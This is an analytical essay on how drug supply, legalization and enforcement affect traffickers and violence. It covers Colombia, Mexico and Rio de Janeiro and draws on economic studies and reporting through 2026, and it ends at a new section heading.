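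Colombian coca growing fell sharply between 2000 and 2015, during intense US-backed eradication and interdiction, then rebounded when peace talks and court rulings left gaps in enforcement. *Coca's Return and the American Overdose Fallout* (Du, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compares US counties that had used more or less cocaine before the rebound, and attributes 1,000 to 1,500 additional American overdose deaths a year in the late 2010s to the new supply. Hansen told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that cocaine is an "experience good", which people must try before they want more of it. Supply therefore creates some of the demand that later keeps suppliers in business.

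The Taliban's ban on opium growing in Afghanistan was a harsher test. Afghanistan produced more than 6,000 tons in 2022. UNODC's *List of findings* puts world output in 2025 at 2,100 tons, more than 70 percent below 2022. Myanmar more than doubled its production, but this was far too little to make up for the loss. So demand doesn't always replace lost suppliers of the same drug, at least within three years. The number of opiate users still stayed about the same, partly because traffickers had stocks to sell. They also seem to be turning to synthetic opioids, which need no poppy fields, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026).

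Synthetic drugs may have their own bottleneck. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that credits Chinese regulation with disrupting the fentanyl supply and reducing American deaths. A Cato Institute article relays a rival explanation, that deaths were returning to their earlier trend after the pandemic and that many of the most vulnerable users had already died. Death counts alone can't settle this, because deaths would fall under either explanation.

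These cases suggest that it matters which part of the trade a state attacks. *Traders, Cops and Robbers* (Anderson and Bandiera, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its model, raids on smugglers can fail because seizing drugs also hurts the thieves who prey on smugglers, and some of those thieves become smugglers. Eradicating crops or persuading people not to buy always shrinks the trade in the model, because both reduce the gap between what smugglers pay and what they can charge.

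### When buyers get a legal supplier

If demand keeps illegal suppliers in business, they should lose their customers once people can buy the same thing legally. Alcohol Prohibition in the United States allows a test, because the ban was later repealed. When Prohibition began, Becker and colleagues write, most legal brewers and distillers left the business, and firms better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. These firms presumably had higher production costs, or they would already have dominated the legal market. After repeal in 1933, their skill at evasion lost most of its value. Legal producers could advertise, use the courts and build large plants, and bootleggers kept only the buyers who wanted to avoid taxes or local bans.

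Violence also seems to have fallen after repeal. The US homicide rate peaked in 1933 and was about a third lower by 1940. The economy was recovering in those years too, so repeal can't explain the whole decline, but a study by Miron, cited by Mansour and colleagues, found that enforcing alcohol and drug prohibition raised the homicide rate. The American Mafia survived the loss of the illegal alcohol market because it had its unions and other rackets.

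Cannabis is the modern case. California legalized it for medical use in 1996, and Colorado and Washington legalized recreational use in 2012. Mexican traffickers had been major suppliers, and they evidently lost much of this business. The weight of cannabis that the US Border Patrol seized fell by more than four-fifths between 2013 and 2019, and a change in search methods is unlikely to explain such a steep drop.

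Gavrilova, Kamada and Zoutman found in *Is Legal Pot Crippling Mexican Drug Trafficking Organisations?* (2019) that medical marijuana laws reduced violent crime by about 13 percent in US states on the Mexican border. The effect was strongest in counties within 350 kilometers of the border and for crimes related to drug trafficking. Legalization in an inland state also reduced crime in the nearest border state, as one would expect if smugglers had less cannabis to carry through it. The pattern fits the explanation that legalization reduced smuggling well, but only three border states had such laws, so local events in one of them could have affected the result.

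There was no such improvement in Mexico, where the homicide rate was more than three times as high in 2018 as in 2007. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that the cartels kept growing through 2021, even as they lost their American cannabis customers. They might have grown faster with those customers, but losing a large market didn't make them collapse.

### Groups that outlive a market

The main objection to explaining organized crime by demand is that a criminal group can switch to another business. It already has gunmen, bribed officials and a frightening reputation, and most of these are useful in more than one trade. Mexican groups, for example, have moved into fentanyl, fuel theft, extortion and illegal mining.

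Fentanyl fits the demand explanation because traffickers are selling another prohibited drug to people who want opioids. Stolen fuel and illegally mined gold are different, because their buyers could get the same goods legally. In those trades, criminal groups exploit pipelines and mines that the state doesn't protect. A shopkeeper who pays extortion may want only to be left alone. Legalizing every drug would still leave criminal groups able to profit from fuel theft, illegal gold mining, and extortion.

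Enforcement can also push criminal groups into other illegal trades. *Fueling Organized Crime* (Battiston, Daniele and colleagues, 2022) compared Mexican municipalities where President Calderón's party had narrowly won or narrowly lost local elections. Where the party won, local governments were more likely to support his war on drugs, and illegal taps on oil pipelines increased more in the following years. Close elections are partly a matter of luck, so the two groups of municipalities should otherwise have been similar. This is good evidence that a crackdown on one illegal trade can cause growth in another.

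Anderson and Bandiera help explain such moves by assuming that smugglers and thieves come from the same pool of workers. When illegal trade shrinks in their model, more of these workers turn to theft or extortion, which makes legal trade less safe too.

A group's new businesses may not fully replace the income from its old ones. A group that starts stealing fuel only after it loses its cannabis customers probably earns less than before, or it would have started sooner. Legalization can therefore weaken a group without eliminating it. How much it weakens the group depends on how much of the group's income came from the lost market and how well the police protect its next victims.

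Demand for drugs explains why someone will usually replace an arrested dealer, but not why the replacement belongs to a powerful group. North America and Western and Central Europe are the world's two largest cocaine markets (UNRIC, *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine*, 2026), yet few dealers in the United States or Western Europe control territory as the Gulf Clan does in Colombia. Collins and colleagues see the main value of enforcement as removing groups before they become strong enough to challenge the state, which police can do even when they can't shrink the drug market.

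## How the cocaine trade outlived the Medellín and Cali cartels

In the mid-1980s, the Medellín cartel processed cocaine in Colombia, carried it to the United States and sold it to wholesalers. The official history of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2021) describes this as the height of the cartel's power. Meanwhile, the rival Cali cartel was taking over northeastern US markets through a system of separate cells. Ten years later, both organizations were gone, and Mexican groups were capturing much of the profit.

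### The hunt for Escobar and the Cali arrests

Pablo Escobar surrendered in 1991 on terms he had negotiated, which included a comfortable prison near Medellín. He escaped in July 1992, when the government tried to move him, and prosecutors later charged 28 guards with helping him. The manhunt lasted 17 months and was the largest in Colombian history, according to the DEA (2026). A special police unit called the Search Bloc led it. According to a newspaper serial reposted on the website rave.ca, DEA agents, US Army Delta Force soldiers and American surveillance experts were at the unit's headquarters.

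Early in 1993, a vigilante group that included drug traffickers and paramilitaries joined the hunt for Escobar. The group called itself Los Pepes, short for "people persecuted by Pablo Escobar", and it killed his associates and burned his properties. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *Colombian Paramilitaries and the United States* (2008) contain evidence linking the US-Colombian task force hunting Escobar to a notorious paramilitary chief. The CIA investigated whether American intelligence had reached Los Pepes. Police killed Escobar in Medellín in December 1993. It is hard to say how much Los Pepes contributed, but they had made it very dangerous to help him.

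The Cali bosses posed as businessmen, and investigators went after their money. The DEA set up front companies that offered to launder drug profits (DEA 2026, chapter on 1994 to 1998). The cartel trusted the DEA's undercover bank enough to ask it to sell a Picasso, a Rubens and a Reynolds, together worth about $15 million. The operation led to 116 arrests in four countries and the seizure of nine tons of cocaine. In June 1995, Colombian police found Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela hiding in a secret closet in Cali. They arrested José Santacruz Londoño in July and Gilberto's brother Miguel on August 6. In a press release that day, the DEA called the three arrests "a mortal blow" (*Arrest of Cali mafia leader*, 1995).

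By then the cartel's campaign money had become a national scandal. It had funded legislators' campaigns and part of Ernesto Samper's winning presidential campaign in 1994. Samper denied knowing about the money, and the lower house of Congress closed the case against him in 1996. The scandal probably made the arrests more likely, because a president suspected of owing his office to the cartel had to avoid looking as if he were protecting the cartel. Police caught Miguel one day before the end of Samper's first year in office.

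Thomas Constantine, who headed the DEA at the time, later told Time magazine that the cocaine business had "atomized" into groups without Cali's wealth or political skill. He had an interest in presenting the campaign as a success, but events since then mostly support him. No trafficking organization has since waged a national war on the Colombian state as Escobar did, or helped finance a winning presidential campaign on Cali's scale. The paramilitaries came closest to regaining such influence, and Colombian courts convicted dozens of legislators for ties to them.

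Time reported that the Cali bosses were thought to be still running their networks from prison after their arrests. Colombia did not extradite the Rodríguez brothers to the United States until 2004 and 2005.

### The Colombian successors

Some of the people who took over came from the old cartels. Juan Carlos Ramírez Abadía, a Cali leader known as Chupeta, surrendered in 1996 and was sentenced to 24 years. He was free by 2002 and became one of the heads of the Norte del Valle cartel, named after the area north of Cali. Brazilian police arrested him in 2007, and by early 2008 the group's other two main leaders were in custody or dead. Norte del Valle was the last big Colombian trafficking group commonly called a cartel.

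Armed groups in the countryside gained more. The Cali cartel had entered the cocaine trade by importing half-finished product from Peru and Bolivia. In the 1990s, eradication in those countries seems to have pushed coca growing into Colombia, as the economist Melissa Dell (2015) notes in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*. Whoever controlled the Colombian countryside could now tax the crop or buy it cheaply. This favored the FARC guerrillas and their enemies in the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), a federation of paramilitary armies. Two of the AUC's leaders, Carlos Castaño and Diego Murillo, had belonged to Los Pepes, so the hunt for Escobar had helped some of the people who later profited from his trade.

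The AUC demobilized by 2006, and some of its mid-level commanders formed new bands, from which the Gulf Clan emerged. The FARC's 2016 peace agreement opened up more territory. In *How the Weak Won the War on Drugs*, an opinion piece published by the British defense institute RUSI, the practitioner Damian Gariglio argues that the state failed to fill the gap the FARC left. He describes a trade made up of small and midsized organizations that specialize in tasks such as transport, storage or finance. They bribe officials whom Escobar would have killed, because they have learned that violence provokes the state.

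Gariglio's description fits the business side of the trade better than the armed groups, which have grown. The Gulf Clan alone had about 10,000 members in FIP's July 2026 count. But Gariglio may be partly right even there, since most of the Gulf Clan's cells are local gangs that its leaders don't directly control. The breakup of the cartels produced many small traffickers but did not stop a large organization from forming later.

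The Gulf Clan's talks with the government in Qatar appear to be over. Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026 after promising to be tough on crime. On September 11, he announced that he was ending all the negotiations with criminal and terrorist organizations that he had inherited. *Colombia’s de la Espriella ends negotiations with armed groups* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) does not include the Gulf Clan in its list of canceled talks, but *Paz total* (El Espectador, 2026) also reports that the government ended every negotiation.

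An offensive was already under way. *Abelardo De la Espriella dice que no van "a aflojar" ofensiva* (Nederr) reports the president's figure of 18,750 arrests since he took office about five weeks earlier. That equals about two-thirds of the membership of Colombia's armed groups, so most of those arrested were presumably not members. FIP's latest count predates the offensive, so it cannot show whether the Gulf Clan has shrunk as a result.

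### How the profit moved to Mexico

In the early 1980s, most cocaine for the American market crossed the Caribbean to Florida by plane or boat. The US government created a task force in South Florida in 1982 and stepped up its patrols, which made this route riskier. Colombian traffickers turned to Mexico, where smugglers had contacts, officials they had bribed and long experience of moving marijuana and heroin across the border. At first the Colombians paid the Mexicans a fee only to carry the cocaine, then took it back on the American side and sold it through their own networks.

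Later the carriers asked for cocaine instead of cash, eventually up to half of a load. The Colombians agreed, and cocaine was a cheap way for them to pay. Suppose an exporter wants to receive 1,000 kilos in the United States and the carrier charges $2,000 a kilo, or $2 million in cash. If the carrier keeps half the load instead, the exporter has to send 2,000 kilos. At Varese's Colombian price of $1,500 a kilo, the extra 1,000 kilos cost him $1.5 million, plus the expense of getting them to Mexico. If the American wholesale price is $20,000 a kilo, the carrier can sell its half for $20 million.

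Giving Mexican carriers their wages in cocaine also turned them into competitors. They had to find buyers for it, so they built wholesale networks in American cities. They could then use their earnings to buy more cocaine directly from Colombian producers. The arrests of 1995 weakened the Cali cartel as these rivals were growing. In 1997, Colombia again allowed the extradition of its citizens, which gave its traffickers another reason to sell their cocaine before it reached the United States.

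By the time of Dell's study, about 90 percent of the cocaine consumed in the United States passed through Mexico, and Mexican traffickers dominated the wholesale trade. The fall of the Colombian cartels probably made the shift to Mexico faster and more complete, but it cannot have started the shift, because the Mexican route was already important while Escobar was alive.

### Seizures in Colombia and killings in Mexico

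Once Colombia and Mexico belonged to the same supply chain, enforcement in one could cause violence in the other. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2020) measured this effect. In 2006, Colombia shifted its effort from destroying coca fields to seizing cocaine and destroying laboratories. Annual seizures rose from 127 tons in 2006 to 203 tons in 2009, and the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 tons to 200. In the paper's model, scarcity raises total revenue from cocaine because demand is inelastic, and cartels fight harder when there is more money to win.

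Cocaine users' demand is only slightly inelastic, with an average price elasticity of −0.84, but a cartel sells to wholesalers, whose demand responds less to price. In 2006, a pure gram cost about $40 when bought in amounts of 10 to 50 grams and $135 in amounts of two grams or less. If the $40 price rose by 10 percent and other costs stayed the same, the retail price would rise by 3 percent. Users would then buy about 2.4 percent less, and wholesale revenue would rise by about 7 percent.

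Violence in Mexico rose while Colombian supply fell, but President Calderón began his war on the cartels in the same period, which could also explain the rise. The researchers therefore used monthly data from December 2006 to December 2010 and allowed for long-term trends. They found that Mexico had more killings in months when Colombian authorities happened to seize more cocaine. A 10 percent increase in seizures raised Mexico's homicide rate by about 0.6 to 0.9 percent, and by 1.2 to 1.6 percent in the fifth of municipalities closest to the US border. Among municipalities with cartels, the increase appeared only where at least two were present, as one would expect if they were fighting over the extra revenue.

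This design would fail if something else drove both seizures and killings in the same months. American intelligence, for example, could have helped both governments carry out raids at the same time. The researchers assume there was no such link.

One study attributes 10 to 14 percent of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009 to the fall in Colombian cocaine supply. This estimate is less secure than the study's monthly results because it assumes that a long decline with several causes had the same effect as a month of unusually large seizures. Seizures explain only part of that decline, since the annual total rose by 76 tons while supply fell by 322 tons. Even if the estimate is right, scarcity explains only a small part of Mexico's violence.

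### Traffic diverted around Mexican towns

Dell used close elections to study displacement inside Mexico, as Battiston and colleagues later did to study fuel theft. Mayors from Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) were more likely to ask for federal help against traffickers. Her main sample has 152 municipalities where the PAN won or lost by five percentage points or less in 2007 or 2008. Municipalities where it won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 residents each year than those where it lost.

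To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of Mexico's road network. In its simplest version, traffickers take the shortest road from the places that produce drugs to a US border crossing or a major port. When a narrowly elected PAN mayor took office, Dell treated that municipality as closed and recalculated the routes. She then checked the predictions against drug seizures in 1,869 other municipalities, data she had not used to draw the routes.

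When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance that authorities seized drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4 to 7 percent, and the value of the seizures rose by about 18 percent. The results were similar when Dell left out the immediate neighbors of the towns with crackdowns, which suggests that the cause was not more active policing across the whole region. Cocaine seizures did not rise. Her predicted routes are for drugs made in Mexico, while cocaine enters the country elsewhere and mostly follows other roads, so a general increase in policing should have turned up more cocaine too. The evidence for diversion is good, although the increase in value was no longer statistically significant when she included elections up to 2010.

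Some violence moved with the drugs. The chance of a drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent in municipalities that gained a route. But Dell estimates that crackdowns caused about 30 times as much violence in the towns where they took place as along the new routes. The real ratio may be lower, because her model misses some of the places traffickers moved to.

### Partial and costly displacement

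Eradication pushed coca from Peru and Bolivia into Colombia, and eradication in Colombia in the 2000s pushed some of it back. By one account that Dell cites, the total area did not change. This is a favorite example of critics of the war on drugs, who often describe displacement as complete, but a constant area does not prove that, because the total might have grown without eradication.

Dell's results cannot prove it either. An 18 percent rise in the value of seizures shows that traffickers moved some drugs to new roads. Calculating what share they moved would require data on how much drug traffic each road carried before and how likely the police were to find it, and nobody has such data. Dell still doubts that the crackdown caused a large, lasting fall in drug supply, partly because Mexican heroin gained market share in the United States at the time.

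American cocaine prices are evidence against complete displacement. Between 2006 and 2009, the price of a pure gram rose from $135 to $185 in small purchases and from $40 to $68 in larger ones. Prices should not have risen this much if other producers and routes had fully replaced the missing Colombian cocaine at the same cost. Calderón's crackdown may have contributed to the increase, but that would mean traffickers had not fully escaped the crackdown either. The effect did not last, as world cocaine production has since reached a record. Displacement was also only partial in the first three years of Afghanistan's opium ban.

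Displacement also costs traffickers money by forcing them off their cheapest routes. Dell estimated a version of her model in which routes cost more to use when they are crowded. The total cost of crowding was 39 times as high at border crossings and ports as on the roads inside Mexico. A crackdown in an inland town may therefore force only a cheap detour, while one at a busy border crossing is harder to avoid.

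One group of traffickers may lose money without their customers paying more. As the trade moved to Mexico, Colombian traffickers lost much of the profit from wholesaling in the United States, but a gram of cocaine was far cheaper for American users in 1996 than in 1980.

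## How crackdowns, leader removal and conditional repression change violence

Crackdowns on drug traffickers have had opposite effects on violence. Killings in Mexico rose steeply after President Calderón sent in the army in 2006. In Rio de Janeiro, violence between drug gangs and the state fell by 68 percent in the years after police and soldiers began occupying the gangs' strongholds in 2008. Lessing (2014), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, attributes the difference mainly to which traffickers the state punished.

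### Why cartels attack the state

Most traffickers avoid the police, since attacking them brings more police. Rebels accept this risk because they hope to win power, but a cartel cannot expect to. Even if it defeated the army, other countries would not accept a state that legalized its own cocaine exports. Lessing concludes that cartels attack the state to change how it treats them.

In 1986 Pablo Escobar openly promised to stop his attacks once Colombia prohibited extradition, and when a constitutional assembly did so in 1991, he announced that he was disbanding his military organization. Lessing calls this use of violence to change the law "violent lobbying." It is rare, partly because a change in the law benefits every trafficker, including those who did none of the fighting. Traffickers much more often use "violent corruption," threatening police officers or judges so that they accept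 smaller bribes.

Bribes can take a large part of a cartel's income. The trafficker who ran Rio's largest favela (a poor, informally built neighborhood) said he regularly paid half his revenue to the police. Another, in the Mexican state of Veracruz, testified to paying $2.5 million a month, about three-quarters of his revenue. A crackdown drives these payments up because officers can charge more for not enforcing the law when enforcement would do more damage to the cartel.

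In Lessing's model, a corrupt officer demands a bribe without knowing exactly how much the cartel has earned. The cartel can pay, hide or fight. Except in extreme cases, the officer does best by demanding

bribe = (L + λ − φ)/2

Suppose enforcement could cost the cartel at most $20,000 (L), the officer expects a punishment of $10,000 for taking bribes (λ), and the cartel is unarmed, so he expects no harm if it fights (φ = 0). The officer demands $15,000. If a crackdown doubles L to $40,000, he demands $25,000. If the cartel then buys guns that limit its loss to $30,000 and expose him to harm he would pay $10,000 to avoid, his demand falls back to $15,000. Sometimes the cartel has earned too little to pay even that, and a shootout follows.

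If officers fear the cartel more than they fear punishment for corruption, a tougher crackdown makes an armed cartel more likely to fight. Officers usually do fear the cartel more where corruption is common, because few who take bribes get caught.

The state can avoid this reaction by treating peaceful cartels more leniently. Suppose it raises L to $40,000 only for cartels that use violence and leaves it at $20,000 for the others. An unarmed cartel again faces a demand of $15,000, so it has no reason to pay for guns. Lessing calls this conditional repression, meaning enforcement that falls hardest on the most violent groups. In his model, enough of it always leads a cartel to hide, however strong the police are. Extreme repression of every cartel would also work, by making resistance too expensive, but few states can afford it. The drawback of conditional repression is that peaceful traffickers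 keep more of their profits.

### Corrupt protection in Mexico

Lessing thinks that Mexico practiced a corrupt form of conditional repression under the PRI. The Federal Security Directorate, a political police force founded in 1947, protected traffickers who paid and kept violence down, and punished those who didn't. Snyder and Durán Martínez (2009), in *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia*, say that officials in such an arrangement must be able to enforce the law, because traffickers won't pay to avoid a threat that officials can't carry out, and must stay in their jobs long enough for traffickers to trust them. It also helps if each official's district matches the territory of the traffickers he protects. Snyder and Durán Martínez expect the least violence where one official protects one group, and the most where many officials deal with many groups.

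Mexico lost these conditions one by one. The government closed the Directorate in 1985 after corruption scandals, and later reforms moved or fired officials more often. In 1989 an opposition party won a state governorship. In 1996 the attorney general's office divided the country among three deputies, each responsible for a scattered set of states. Traffickers moving a load north now had to bribe more people and had more trouble working out whom to bribe. The Gulf cartel created its first paramilitary group in 1997.

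The timing fits, but the evidence on killings is weak. Mexico's overall homicide rate fell during the 1990s. Drug-related killings could still have risen, since they were only 20 to 25 percent of all homicides even in 2006 and 2007, but there are no official figures for the 1990s. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) cites a count of 150 to 275 deaths a year from fighting between cartels from 1996 to 2003. The death toll from 2007 onward was at least ten times as high. The end of PRI protection probably made Mexico more vulnerable, but it can't explain by itself why killings rose so sharply a decade later.

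### When rival cartels can keep the peace

Cartels kill each other far more often than they kill police or soldiers. By Lessing's figure, fighting among cartels accounts for about 88 percent of Mexico's drug-related homicides. Castillo and Kronick model this fighting as a contest over smuggling routes, in which each cartel's share of the routes equals its share of all spending on gunmen and weapons. A cartel then earns

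profit = Π × g/(g + G) − g

where Π is the total profit from drugs before the cost of fighting, g is the cartel's own spending on fighting, and G is its rivals' spending.

Suppose two cartels contest a profit of 100. If they meet only once, each spends 25 on the fight, because spending 1 more would bring in only 0.98, and spending 1 less would lose 1.02. Each cartel gets half the routes, worth 50, and keeps 25 after paying for the fight. If drug seizures push up prices and raise the total profit to 120, each spends 30. Seizures raise total profit when demand for drugs is inelastic, and the researchers estimate that they do so even when demand is slightly elastic, down to an elasticity of about −1.1.

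Cartels that face each other year after year can do better by dividing the routes and not fighting. Each then earns 50 a year. A cartel that breaks the agreement can take almost the whole 100 for one year with a small surprise attack, but afterwards both cartels fight and it earns only 25 a year. Let β be the value it places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. Peace holds if

50/(1 − β) ≥ 100 + 25β/(1 − β)

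which simplifies to β ≥ 2/3. With a total profit of 120, the three amounts become 60, 120 and 30, and the threshold is still two-thirds. This would explain why Colombia's cartels stayed at peace with each other in the late 1970s and early 1980s while their profits surged. More rivals make peace harder. Three cartels need a β of at least three-quarters.

β also depends on whether a leader expects to be around next year. Take a leader who would value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's if he were sure to keep his position. If he has a 90 percent chance of keeping it, his β is 0.81 and peace holds. If the government starts hunting cartel leaders and his chance falls to 55 percent, his β is about 0.5 and he is better off attacking. Leader removal can therefore break a peace that high profits did not. Castillo and Kronick think this happened in Mexico. In their data, seizures did not lead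 to more killings among cartels before 2006, when leaders could still plan ahead, though they did afterwards.

Even at a β of 0.5, the two cartels in the model can still keep to an agreement under which each spends only about 3 on fighting, far below the 25 of an all-out war. Shorter horizons alone would therefore produce a war like Mexico's only if leaders saw almost no future for themselves, or if the cartels failed to find the best agreement still open to them. The model assumes a fixed number of cartels, so it leaves out cartels that break up after their leaders are removed.

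Castillo and Kronick also conclude that the state can be sure of lowering both violence and drug supply only if it targets the cartel that broke the peace. If it seizes more drugs from every cartel whenever violence rises, prices go up and the cartel that started the fighting profits. If it hunts every cartel's leaders instead, breaking the peace becomes riskier, but the other leaders may become too short-sighted to punish whoever did it. Hunting only the leaders of the cartel that broke the peace lowers violence without these side effects, and seizing only that cartel's drugs almost always does too. With six equal cartels, such seizures would backfire only if the price elasticity of demand were between about −0.17 and zero, and many estimates for cocaine lie between −0.9 and −1.

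Conditional repression requires the state to know who broke the rule. Lessing notes that Mexican traffickers sometimes commit violence in a rival's territory to bring the police down on him, and targeted repression makes this tactic more rewarding. Targeting one group can also look like favoritism toward another, or be a cover for it. When President Vicente Fox sent troops to Nuevo Laredo in 2004, many people suspected him of helping the Sinaloa cartel. Calderón faced similar accusations, which is one reason he insisted on fighting all cartels equally.

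### Killings after a leader's removal

In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) measured what happened after the Mexican government captured or killed 18 cartel leaders and 119 lieutenants between December 2006 and December 2010. Lieutenants ran a cartel's business in a particular region. The researchers compared each municipality that had a capture with a weighted mix of municipalities that had none, chosen so that their homicides had followed a similar course over the previous five and a half years. A simple comparison of places with and without captures would be misleading, because the government may catch leaders where cartels are already fighting. They measured drug-related violence by killings of men aged 15 to 39, because these best matched the government's own count.

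In the six months after a leader's removal, killings of these men were 31 percent higher than before in the same municipalities, and 37 percent higher than in the comparison group. Killings of other people rose by about 34 percent. After six months, neither increase was statistically significant. In neighboring municipalities, killings of other people were 30 to 34 percent higher in the second six months after the removal, possibly because local gangs that had worked for the cartel lost their boss and turned to kidnapping and extortion.

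Removing a cartel lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened. But over the next six months, the government's count of drug-related killings rose about 50 percent more in neighboring municipalities with a port, airport, rail crossing or US border crossing than in other neighbors. Cartels have more reason to fight over these places.

The results for leaders come from only 13 municipalities. Matching past homicides also can't rule out that something else changed at the time of the capture, such as the arrival of troops. Lindo and Padilla-Romo's *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* makes that explanation less likely. It independently found more killings after captures, mainly of working-age men, and no sign that the first major military operations increased homicides. Domestic violence and infant mortality did not change, so generally worsening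 local conditions are also an unlikely cause.

Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, expects a weakened group to fight less at first and violence to rise later as the group fragments. Calderón and colleagues instead found an immediate increase, which fits a struggle over the succession or an attack by rivals who see a chance to take territory.

Their design can't test Castillo and Kronick's explanation. If a campaign against cartel leaders makes all the leaders impatient, killings should also rise in the comparison municipalities, and comparing the two groups would hide that shared increase. If that explanation is right, the full effect of leader removal was larger than 31 to 37 percent.

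### Mexico from 2024 to 2026

In late July 2024, a son of the imprisoned Sinaloa cartel leader Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán kidnapped Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, one of the cartel's founders, and delivered him to the United States. According to El Español's *Sinaloa, dos años bajo el fuego* (2026), his capture destroyed a balance that had let Sinaloa's big trafficking families coexist for decades. On September 9, war broke out between the Chapitos, led by Guzmán's sons, and Zambada's followers, the Mayos.

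There were 1,830 homicides in the first year, 300 percent more than in the preceding period, according to El Punto Crítico's *Cumple dos años guerra en Cártel de Sinaloa* (2026). By September 2026 the total was over 3,800, along with more than 4,400 abductions. The two homicide figures come from different sources, but they suggest that the second year was about as deadly as the first. The violence therefore lasted much longer than the six months in which Calderón and colleagues found a clear effect. Part of the reason may be that Zambada's followers had a betrayal to avenge as well as a leader to replace.

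Mexico's government sent more than 15,000 soldiers to Sinaloa and made 3,924 arrests in two years. Verza (2026), in *Mexico’s most powerful cartels adapt*, reports that the government has arrested hundreds of people from both factions, which have replaced them with increasingly young recruits. In Castillo and Kronick's terms, this repression responds to violence without singling out whoever started it, so neither faction can expect relief by being the first to stop.

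Jalisco New Generation, the country's other dominant cartel, replaced its leader without an internal war. In February 2026 the army killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as "El Mencho". Violence across 20 states left more than 70 people dead but ended within days, and his stepson, Juan Carlos González Valencia, took over. Jalisco has a pyramidal command structure, according to the security analyst David Saucedo, while Verza describes Sinaloa as a confederation of groups. Calderón and colleagues had suggested that centralized organizations might be *more* vulnerable to losing a leader. Jalisco is a counterexample, although the government made the succession easier by arresting a possible rival of González Valencia two months later.

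Lessing's theory also doesn't fit Jalisco well. The United States has designated both cartels as terrorist organizations and offers $25 million for González Valencia, so his cartel can hardly expect leniency in return for restraint. If corruption is common, the theory predicts a long fight with the state. Perhaps Jalisco still gets enough protection from local officials to make hiding worthwhile, but this is hard for outsiders to check.

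In November 2026, Mexican forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, who led his own trafficking group in northern Sinaloa and had switched sides from the Chapitos to Zambada's followers. Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11* (2026) describes the violence that followed. Vanda Felbab-Brown of Brookings told Verza that the arrest fits a new US-backed effort to target the cartels' middle ranks, which she considers far more effective than pursuing only the top bosses. The earlier finding on lieutenants partly supports her view, but Meza Flores controlled territory and could switch sides, so removing him may have effects closer to those of removing a leader.

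Meanwhile, the official national average fell from 86.9 homicides a day in September 2024 to 43.4 in October 2026. Crítica's *Homicidos dolosos se redujeron 50 por ciento* (2026) points out that the average had barely changed since August. The decline since 2024 is hard to reconcile with Castillo and Kronick's model, because a nationwide campaign against cartel leaders should have made them all more impatient and increased fighting among cartels.

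The homicide statistics may miss some killings because the victims disappeared. In Sinaloa, reported abductions outnumber homicides, and El Punto Crítico's *Vive Sinaloa prolongada guerra interna por control delictivo* (2026) gives estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 people missing since the war began. But the official count shows nearly 16,000 fewer homicides a year. Hidden killings would have to have risen by as much to cancel out that fall, and Felbab-Brown says only that disappearances have not declined. Extortion has not declined either, and the state has not retaken the territory that cartels control. Most plausibly, fewer people are dying while the cartels keep much of their power. Leader removal split a cartel in Sinaloa, with catastrophic results, but killings elsewhere still fell sharply.

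### Rio de Janeiro's pacification program

Before 2008, Rio's police raided favelas with little regard for whether traffickers resisted. A study of police shootings cited by Lessing found that officers killed more than eight nonwhite people in favelas for every one they wounded. Among white people outside the favelas, the ratio was about two to one. A trafficker who expected the police to shoot him anyway had good reason to shoot first. In 2007 the police killed a record 1,330 civilians.

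The pacification program, which began the following year, gave traffickers an alternative. The state government announced each occupation in advance so they could leave or put away their guns. Community police units then stayed in the favela and put preventing violence ahead of stopping drug sales. When a television crew filmed dealers at work in an occupied favela, the state's security secretary, José Beltrame, pointed out that none of them appeared to be armed.

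In November 2010, 2,700 police and soldiers entered Alemão, a group of favelas where they expected to face from 500 to more than 1,000 armed traffickers. Beltrame had warned American officials of "traumatic violence", but the operation took a few hours and three people died. A year later the state occupied Rocinha, the city's largest favela, without firing a shot.

Overwhelming force could also explain these results, since even in Lessing's model enough force makes cartels hide. An earlier program, although much smaller, is better evidence for conditional repression because violence fell when it began and rose when it ended. In 2001, police in a handful of favelas told traffickers not to carry guns openly, sell drugs near schools or employ children, and did not actively pursue those who obeyed. Homicides fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a hard-liner replaced the commander, police violence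 rose, and the traffickers went back to fighting.

The gains from pacification also didn't last. InSight Crime, a news site on organized crime in the Americas, reports that early success created demand for more police units than the state could properly staff and fund. Violence returned, and some officers used excessive force. Lessing told the site that the program couldn't expand quickly enough while staying true to its principles. Police abuse especially damages this kind of program because traffickers have no reason to stay unarmed if officers attack them anyway.

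On October 28, 2025, about 2,500 police officers raided Alemão and the neighboring Penha favelas to arrest members of the Red Command (Comando Vermelho), Rio's largest gang. Traffickers fought back, and more than 120 people died, including several police officers. When the state sent a similar number of people into Alemão in 2010, three people died. Lessing's theory would predict more deaths when police come for the traffickers themselves and give them no chance to leave, as they did in 2025. But the gang had also had years to rearm, so the comparison is not a clean test of the theory.

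Lessing believes that the larger obstacle to conditional repression is often political, since voters may see leniency toward peaceful traffickers as weakness or corruption. El Salvador's gang truce, which began in 2012, coincided with a sharp fall in homicides, but the way the government handled it turned the public against further negotiations. A later government chose mass arrests instead. Colombia has used a version that is easier to defend to voters. Since Escobar's death, it has concentrated arrests and extraditions on the most prominent and troublesome traffickers, which a former DEA official called "mowing the lawn". The government can present this as toughness because it never has to promise anything to the others. But traffickers have to guess which behavior will make them the next target, and Lessing thinks deterrence needs "a bright line".

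## Criminal rule over neighbourhoods and prisons

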